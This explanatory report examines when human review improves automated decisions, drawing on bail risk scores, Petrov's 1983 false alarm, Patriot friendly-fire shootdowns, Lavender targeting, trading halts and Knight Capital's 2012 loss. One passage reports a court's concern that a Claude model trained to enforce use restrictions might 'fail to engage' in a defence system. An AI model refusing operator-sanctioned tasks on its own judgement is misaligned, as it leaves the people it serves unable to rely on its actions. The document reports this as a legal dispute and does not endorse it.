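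Angelova and colleagues ran a similar test on each of their two groups. The weaker judges did worse than predictions of their own decisions, while the better judges did better than predictions of theirs. A program that imitated the better judges from the recorded facts would therefore do worse than the judges themselves.

### Recording the broken leg

A court could try to keep the 40 good overrides in the example and prevent the other 160. It could, for instance, let a judge override the score only if she names a fact that the algorithm lacked. The court could then check which kinds of facts predict misconduct, add those to the algorithm and tell judges to ignore the rest. The better judges' information about mental health, drug use and money looks fairly easy to record, and the pretrial agency's officers already record some of it.

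Once the court had done this, the person's main job would be to find the facts, for example by interviewing the defendant or calling his family. That work can matter a great deal, but it comes before the decision and doesn't require anyone to approve the result.

Some facts would still be too rare for any form to include, which was Meehl's original point. A language model could probably recognise many of them if someone described them in ordinary words, because it doesn't need a separate field for each. It might also treat too many cases as exceptions, as people do. I know of no study that has tested this on bail cases with a current model, so it is unclear how much of the better judges' advantage a program could reproduce.

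### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic study had to reconstruct what would have happened without the judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether a defendant had to deposit cash to be released or could sign a promise to return. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judges saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses the defendant's age and criminal history.

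Random assignment removes much of the problem of missing outcomes, because both groups of cases contain about the same share of defendants who would behave well if released without cash bail. If fewer of those defendants are released without cash bail in one group, the judges must have imposed more needless bail there.

In interim data from 1,891 cases, the recommendation raised the judges' rate of agreement with it only from about 70% to 76%, and their decisions were no more accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

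The recommendation alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed more needless bail. The apparent conflict with the result from the mid-Atlantic city arises because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Wisconsin recommendation called for cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judges imposed it in about 25%. A rule that harsh will produce many needless bail decisions even if it ranks defendants well. Violent crime occurred in only 5% of cases, so when that is the outcome, cash bail for 36% of defendants must be needless for most of them.

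The two results are compatible. The score may rank defendants better than most judges do, while the Wisconsin judges chose a better overall level of leniency than the people who set the cutoff. If so, the court could correct the cutoff once instead of relying on a judge to correct it in every case. The trial can't confirm this, because Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't test the score with a cutoff that matched the judges' leniency. They also tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judges.

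### Combinations of people and AI in general

Bail is unusual in some ways, but experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

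People with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
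| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for human review. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one set of experiments, and the AI was 73% accurate on both. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, so each caught some of the other's mistakes. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. They suggest this is because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

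Human review that helps a weak system can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewers stay just as good. Since these experiments ended in 2023, AI has overtaken people on many more tasks, so human review probably makes results worse more often now. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an attempt to keep such comparisons current by adding new studies automatically.

The average loss doesn't show that combining people and AI has to fail. The experiments varied widely, and many used students or paid online workers. Comparing the combination with whichever did better alone is also slightly unfair, because in a small experiment the better performer may have done better partly by luck. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small average gain, but it was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

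Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each decision. With this feedback, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17). Explanations of the AI's output seemed to help people who got feedback and harm those who didn't. The evidence is tentative, because none of the studies assigned feedback at random and the results are barely consistent with no difference between the two conditions.

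If feedback matters, bail judges have little opportunity to learn from it. They never find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to another judge. This would help explain why more experienced judges did no better.

Recent work in medicine fits the same pattern when one separates the two comparisons. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for teams of people and AI. But *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, found no significant difference between doctors assisted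 by AI and the AI alone, but it was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

### What a misconduct rate doesn't measure

A judge deciding bail has to do more than predict what a defendant will do. The judge also has to weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk to others, and should treat people fairly. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detained defendants lose about $30,000 in earnings and government benefits. A judge who releases a man with a high score may agree that he is risky but think the risk doesn't justify jail.

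This reply is right about what is at stake, but it doesn't justify most of the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. The comparison held the release rate fixed, so the score would have detained no more people than the judges did. The judges were also legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges were pursuing other goals, such as preventing the most serious crimes. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the score.

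The evidence on fairness is somewhat more favorable to the judges. About a third of them had smaller racial gaps than the score in release rates for defendants equally likely to get into trouble. But these judges also tended to be more accurate, so the others don't seem to have given up accuracy for fairness. New arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, though. If the police arrest some groups more readily than others, a score that predicts arrests well will reproduce that difference.

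Someone has to decide how bad it is to jail a person needlessly compared with releasing a person who goes on to commit a crime, and data on misconduct cannot settle that. In the Wisconsin trial, the judges clearly did better than the recommendation at preventing missed court dates only if one needless demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. A legislature or court could openly set one weight for all judges. If each judge sets her own, a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is working that night, which is hard to defend as fair.

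Responsibility for a decision can also change what judges do without improving their judgement. In two studies, judges seem to have responded partly to who would get the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because they reduced the judges' liability if something went wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

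A defendant might still want a person to hear him before he loses his freedom, regardless of accuracy, and some laws give people a right to a human decision. But in the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, announced the decision over a video link in less than five minutes and usually asked the defendant nothing.

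## Missile warning and air defence

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and he correctly decided that it was false. People often cite him as proof that a human must stay in the loop.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that monitored Oko, the Soviet network of early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, according to RFE/RL, alarm bells rang and his screen turned bright red. The system showed one American intercontinental missile in flight, and then four more. Petrov had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command. He decided it was false less than five minutes after the alert began, according to a press account repeated in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened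 on this day 30 years ago* (2013). The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because a real attack would have been much larger. His briefings had described an American strike as an attempt to overwhelm Soviet defences at once, and five missiles could do little damage. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. According to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, which reproduces an encyclopaedia article, the alarm had also passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

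In 2013 Petrov said he had never been sure at the time that the alarm was false. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that he called his decision partly an educated guess, apparently meaning his inference from the number of missiles. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, he told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He relaxed only after the missiles had failed to arrive, about 23 minutes later.

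The lack of any radar contact was weaker evidence than it sounds. Ground radar detects missiles only once they rise above its horizon, which would have taken some minutes more, so Petrov would probably have seen nothing on radar at that point even in a real attack. The number of missiles told him more. Suppose, with invented figures, that on any given night there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. An alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 50 would start with so few missiles, compared with half of all false alarms, the odds of a real attack become

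$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/1{,}000}\times\frac{1/50}{1/2}=0.004$$

or a chance of about 0.4%.

A program could have done this calculation if given the figures. It could also have reached Petrov's verdict with a simpler rule that treated a warning of fewer than 20 missiles as unconfirmed until ground radar detected them too. The Soviet military later corrected the fault similarly, by checking the warnings against a satellite in a different orbit.

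Petrov therefore had knowledge that the system of 1983 couldn't use, like the emergency doctors who knew things beyond their nine recorded inputs. But his main reason for doubting the warning came from official briefings, so somebody could have built it into the software. Nobody seems to have foreseen that the software would need it. Petrov only had to notice that the warning didn't fit what he knew about how wars start, which he could do without foreseeing the problem or knowing anything about sunlight and clouds. A language model could now attempt the same comparison, though it would be hard to show that it was reliable enough for this job.

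His reasoning also had the same weakness as the 20-missile rule. Both would have failed to identify a real attack if the briefings had been wrong, or if the United States had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command centres.

Petrov's one correct decision is little evidence of how reliable such officers are. An officer who judged only one warning in twenty correctly could still have got this one right, and Petrov is famous because he did. By his own account, colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack, so the outcome may have depended on who was on shift. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors might have doubted it too.

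Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so a program that dismissed all of them would have been right every time, but it would also dismiss a real attack. Judging whether officers can distinguish real attacks from false alarms therefore also requires knowing how often they miss real attacks, which only simulations can measure. Petrov's case shows that a person can catch an error that the system's designers hadn't anticipated. This is a reason to want someone in his position, though it doesn't show how often that person would catch such errors.

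### How Patriot fired on friendly aircraft

Patriot is a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Switching modes therefore moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

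Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in more cluttered airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the US Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews had to defend against Scud ballistic missiles, and Hawley considers such engagements too fast and complex for a person to control directly. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres is in the air for about three minutes. In that time the crew has to detect it, classify it and launch an interceptor, which probably leaves seconds to decide whether to stop a launch.

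In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery fired in self-defence, killing both crew members. The Register (2004) reports that the British inquiry blamed a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a radio query from friendly forces. The inquiry also found that the Patriot crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped identify the plane.

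Commanders then apparently wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

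The Army had added a human check, but the launch went ahead because the director gave an order that amounted to an approval. The director either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would authorise. A developer who approves a script without knowing what it contains makes a similar mistake.

### Training, trust and vigilance

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But the board found that the identification equipment performed very poorly and that batteries had weak links to other air defences. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. The board found that this approach suited heavy missile attacks much better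 than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions.

Of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, 2 hit friendly aircraft, so an operator who assumed that Patriot was right whenever it was about to fire would have been wrong 18% of the time. The share was this high because there were so few enemy missiles. Measured against the 41,000 missions flown, the error rate looks very low, at about one in 20,000.

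Operators were poorly prepared to notice such errors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which found that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some aircraft-tracking skills decline. Hawley adds that the Army had cut training after 1991, used less experienced crews, and emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

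Better training may not be enough, because people find it very hard to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper. The board was more optimistic and recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Later experience gives Hawley's doubts some support. By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. However, Hawley thought training was still too short, so those tests don't show what a well-trained crew could do.

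An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director seems a good example of Elish's "moral crumple zone".

The physicist Theodore Postol suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any aircraft while Iraq's air force was grounded. A rule against firing at aircraft might not have prevented either launch, because Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile and was firing at a nonexistent missile when it hit the F/A-18. A program that held fire when another radar contradicted Patriot's classification could have helped more and acted within seconds, but it would have needed the links between systems that the board found missing. The board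 also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would need no judgement from the operator at the moment of firing.

### What it costs to wait

Petrov and the Patriot crews had to decide under very different conditions:

| | Petrov, 1983 | Patriot crews, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Less than five minutes | Probably seconds |
| Information beyond the warning | Briefings on American strategy, doubts about the satellites | Very little, because of weak links to other systems |
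| Result of doing nothing | Petrov's superiors receive no warning from him | In automatic mode, Patriot fires |
| Cost of wrongly holding back | Less time to retaliate | A missile may hit the battery or the area it protects |

The harm from waiting may matter most. Petrov's warning could have given Soviet leaders more time to respond, but it couldn't have stopped the missiles. Losing some of that time could have been serious if they wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed, but radar still had time to confirm or contradict the satellites. A Patriot crew that waits for confirmation may be dead before it comes. Part of what Petrov contributed was therefore a delay until better evidence arrived, which a program could also have provided if someone had thought to require it.

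After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped letting Patriot units fire without its permission, even in self-defence. They didn't fire again in that campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them, so the rule did no harm.

### Twenty seconds for each Lavender target

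A Patriot crew has to decide before the incoming missile arrives, but an army planning its own strikes can often choose how much time to spend on each target. The Straits Times notes that a system can leave the final decision to people and still greatly increase the number of targets they have to consider.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said it used AI to rate how likely people were to belong to armed groups, and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human beyond a stamp of approval. According to the investigation, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications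 were wrong.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The officers' account of rushed reviews could still be true, because analysts may not have followed those rules. But the two accounts of what Lavender does contradict each other, and outsiders can't easily check either.

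If the officers are right, human review could hardly have caught the system's errors, since a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check. A program could have done the same check. A staff shortage wouldn't explain the haste well. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. About 18 people could spend an hour on each name within a year, which seems feasible for an army deciding whom to kill. Some strikes, though, may have depended on acting before the target moved.

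### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

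The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. The US government has explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the circumstances, and that it can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive requires testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review.

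A commander can therefore exercise the required judgement in advance, much as a developer does by writing an allow rule. This makes sense if the commander can predict what the weapon will encounter. The officers who left Patriot in automatic mode over Iraq also exercised judgement, but they misjudged how the system would behave among so many friendly aircraft. Hawley recalls an older requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined and often meant little more than having someone at the console. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in use. This was true of Patriot's automatic mode, in which operators could do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

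In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that he gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ran out in early September, but it isn't clear whether a new version exists. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

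The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true because the guidance concerns future systems and the official was describing current ones.

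### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US government was partly about whether the company could demand more human control than the government requires of itself. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let its Claude models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", which could include weapons that Anthropic's terms ruled out, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target.

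When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

Anthropic argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon argues that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic's argument would weaken as models improved, so it doesn't depend on human review being different in kind. The Pentagon's argument is about authority and would apply however reliable the models were. Someone could consistently accept both and conclude that the decision belongs to the Pentagon, but that it should choose not to use such weapons for now.

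Courts have reached different results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company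 that openly builds in safety restrictions. The majority was concerned about the consequences of not acting, the same concern that led the Army to use Patriot's automatic mode. But a model refusing a task is a different safeguard from a person withholding approval, and neither ruling decided whether a person must approve the use of force.

In October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk in the meantime, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation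 Upheld* (2026).

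## Trading halts that work without a human verdict

Waiting a few seconds can be fatal for a Patriot crew, but it usually does little harm to a financial market. Exchanges therefore use automatic halts, where a program stops trading for a set time without anyone judging whether the trades were sensible. These halts help show how useful a delay is without human review.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

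American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. It then lost another 573 points, or 5.5%, in five minutes.

A staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the fall largely to one sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if short-term traders were only passing the same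 contracts back and forth.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to a passage of the findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Over the same period, among investors who wanted to change their holdings, net sellers sold over 80,000 contracts and net buyers bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the rest. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, finds that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell.

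At 2:45:28, the Stop Logic program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, so no one ended the fall by deciding that the sale was a mistake.

### What five seconds can do

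In an invented example, programs are about to sell 900 contracts at any price. Buyers already in the market will take 300 at $100, 300 at $97 and 300 at $90. Other buyers would take 600 at $99, but their orders need three seconds to arrive. If trading continues, the last 300 contracts sell for $90. If the exchange halts trading for five seconds, all 900 can sell for at least $99, without any buyer changing their mind about the price or anyone asking whether the sellers had good reasons.

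A halt can also interrupt a feedback loop. No contracts trade during the halt, so no new volume can make a program like the mutual fund company's sell faster.

The five-second halt didn't depend on anyone knowing why prices were falling. Five seconds is a long time for programs that send orders, but too short for a person to find the cause. In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie points out that people can usually tell a plausible story about how news moved prices over a day, whereas trading measured in thousandths of a second shows strange rhythms and spasms. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash. They found no market manipulation, but in 2015 British police arrested a London trader, Navinder Sarao, on American charges that included manipulating the E-mini on the day of the crash.

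The formula for the value of review, which compared an approval prompt with acting at once, gives a pause like this no credit. A reviewer who approves everything stops nothing harmful, so the value of review is just $-c$, the cost of waiting. But the formula assumes that the action is worth the same after the wait. If $U_0$ is what the action is worth now and $U_d$ what it will be worth after a delay of length $d$, a pause without a verdict has the value

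$$V_{\text{pause}} = E[U_d] - E[U_0] - c$$

A pause is worthwhile only if it improves the action enough to outweigh the harm of the delay. A sale can get a better price within seconds if buyers are about to arrive. Deleting the wrong folder does the same damage five seconds later, so a timer on an agent's delete command helps only if a person or a program uses the time to stop the deletion.

A human verdict can help even if waiting improves nothing, because it lets some actions through and blocks others, whereas the E-mini halt delayed all orders, whether sensible or foolish.

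FIA's *Best Practices for Exchange Volatility Control Mechanisms* (2023), a futures industry paper, recommends controls that soften extreme short-term price movements caused by operational errors or a temporary imbalance between buyers and sellers, without getting in the way of price changes that reflect new information. The formula recommends controls in much the same situations. Time eases a temporary shortage of buyers but usually doesn't improve bad news about a company.

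### Did the halt cause the recovery?

Later that month, the SEC and CFTC (2010) showed a slide that read "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality". This establishes when the rebound began, but not that the halt caused it. Stop Logic acts when prices are moving unusually fast, and very fast falls may often reverse anyway as low prices attract buyers. We can't know what prices would have done that afternoon without the halt. I think it probably helped, because prices turned within seconds of it while the large seller was still active, but we can't tell from one event how much.

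Other halts had worse results. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, market-wide halts stopped American share trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 closed lower than when the halt began, as one would expect if prices were falling because of real news.

Halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China began halting share trading when prices fell 5% and closing the market for the day when they fell 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which made it close sooner. A fairer test of halts would compare many falls that were just large enough to trigger one with similar falls that were just too small.

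### The traders who withdrew

People did make decisions on 6 May, mostly in the market for individual shares. Many firms' trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, which gave traders a chance to look at what was happening and decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. According to the joint findings, some traders offered worse prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely.

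A firm that didn't trust its price data could reasonably withdraw, but when many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Sell orders then reached *stub quotes*, placeholder offers at prices nobody expects to trade at, and some shares sold for a cent. As traders came back, most prices returned to roughly normal by about 3 p.m.

The automatic halt in the E-mini came just before a recovery, while the human decisions that followed the firms' own halts made the fall in some shares worse. The traders didn't necessarily judge badly, because each was deciding what was safest for one firm and none was responsible for keeping the market going.

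### Cancelling trades at 60%

After the market closed, the exchanges had to decide which trades should stand. They voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from a reference price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. The reference was roughly the price before the sudden fall.

For a share that had been worth $40, the cutoff for canceling a trade was $16. Someone who sold at $16 got the shares back, while someone who sold at $16.10 was left $23.90 a share worse off. Any cutoff treats some nearly identical trades differently. The exchanges also chose this one after the trades had happened, so a person buying shares at 2:46 p.m. couldn't know whether the purchase would be canceled. An SEC order from that September describes the process as "not sufficiently clear or transparent".

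Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought the $40 share at $15 and resold it at $30 a few minutes later. The exchange cancels the purchase, but the resale stands because $30 is only 25% below the reference price. He now owes someone a share he doesn't have, and if he has to buy it at $40, his $15 profit becomes a $10 loss. Traders who fear this have a reason to stop buying in a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

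Once the exchanges had settled on 60%, a program could have applied it to every trade in moments. People had to choose the threshold, but they can do that beforehand. In September 2010 the SEC approved uniform treatment for events involving twenty or more securities, and gave FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, less discretion to depart from fixed standards under its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. In the largest events, the rule now cancels trades at least 30% away from the reference price. FINRA can still choose which moment the reference price comes from, and in a fast fall that choice may matter as much as the percentage.

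### Price bands and circuit breakers

The first change after the crash came in June 2010, when the SEC (2010) approved trial rules that paused trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

Price bands later replaced those pauses. They prevent trades at prices more than a set percentage above or below a share's recent average, generally 5% for large companies and 10% for smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate *circuit breakers* cover the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

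CME now also uses a control called Velocity Logic, as Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) explains. When a contract's price moves too far too fast, the exchange returns the contract to its pre-open state and then reopens it.

Price bands prevent many bad trades, so fewer have to be cancelled. For this reason, FINRA proposed cancelling trades in fewer circumstances during normal trading hours, according to a 2022 SEC notice. Eric Noll, who led a group advising the SEC on market quality, had earlier suggested that any trade inside the band should stand, according to Markets Media.

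Automatic halts still go wrong in their own ways. On 24 August 2015, about 83% of trading halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other securities. A halt can prevent people from trading such a fund while the shares it holds still trade normally.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital traded shares for about 45 minutes while staff tried to find the cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

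Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Its servers still held old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and never retested the old code.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code, so the signal would still start that code on the eighth server.

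On 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight's staff e-mails at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. The 97 e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

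Senior staff were on the loop and saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no procedure for stopping SMARS.

The staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused those servers to run the old code too. Unlike the Patriot crews, they had time to act, but they misjudged the cause and tested their diagnosis in the live market.

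Most of the missing safeguards didn't need a person to approve anything:

| Safeguard | What a program could have done | What would remain for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the installation | Compare the software on all eight servers | Find out why one differs |
| Response to the 97 e-mails | Keep SMARS from trading until someone clears the error | Diagnose and clear the error |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Stop SMARS when it trades more than customers ordered | Decide when it is safe to restart |
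| Limit on the firm's total exposure | Block new orders at the limit | Decide how much the firm may risk |

A second technician could have done the first check, and the SEC notes that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. But a program can compare eight servers more reliably than a person can. Comparing the orders required no human knowledge either, because another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete.

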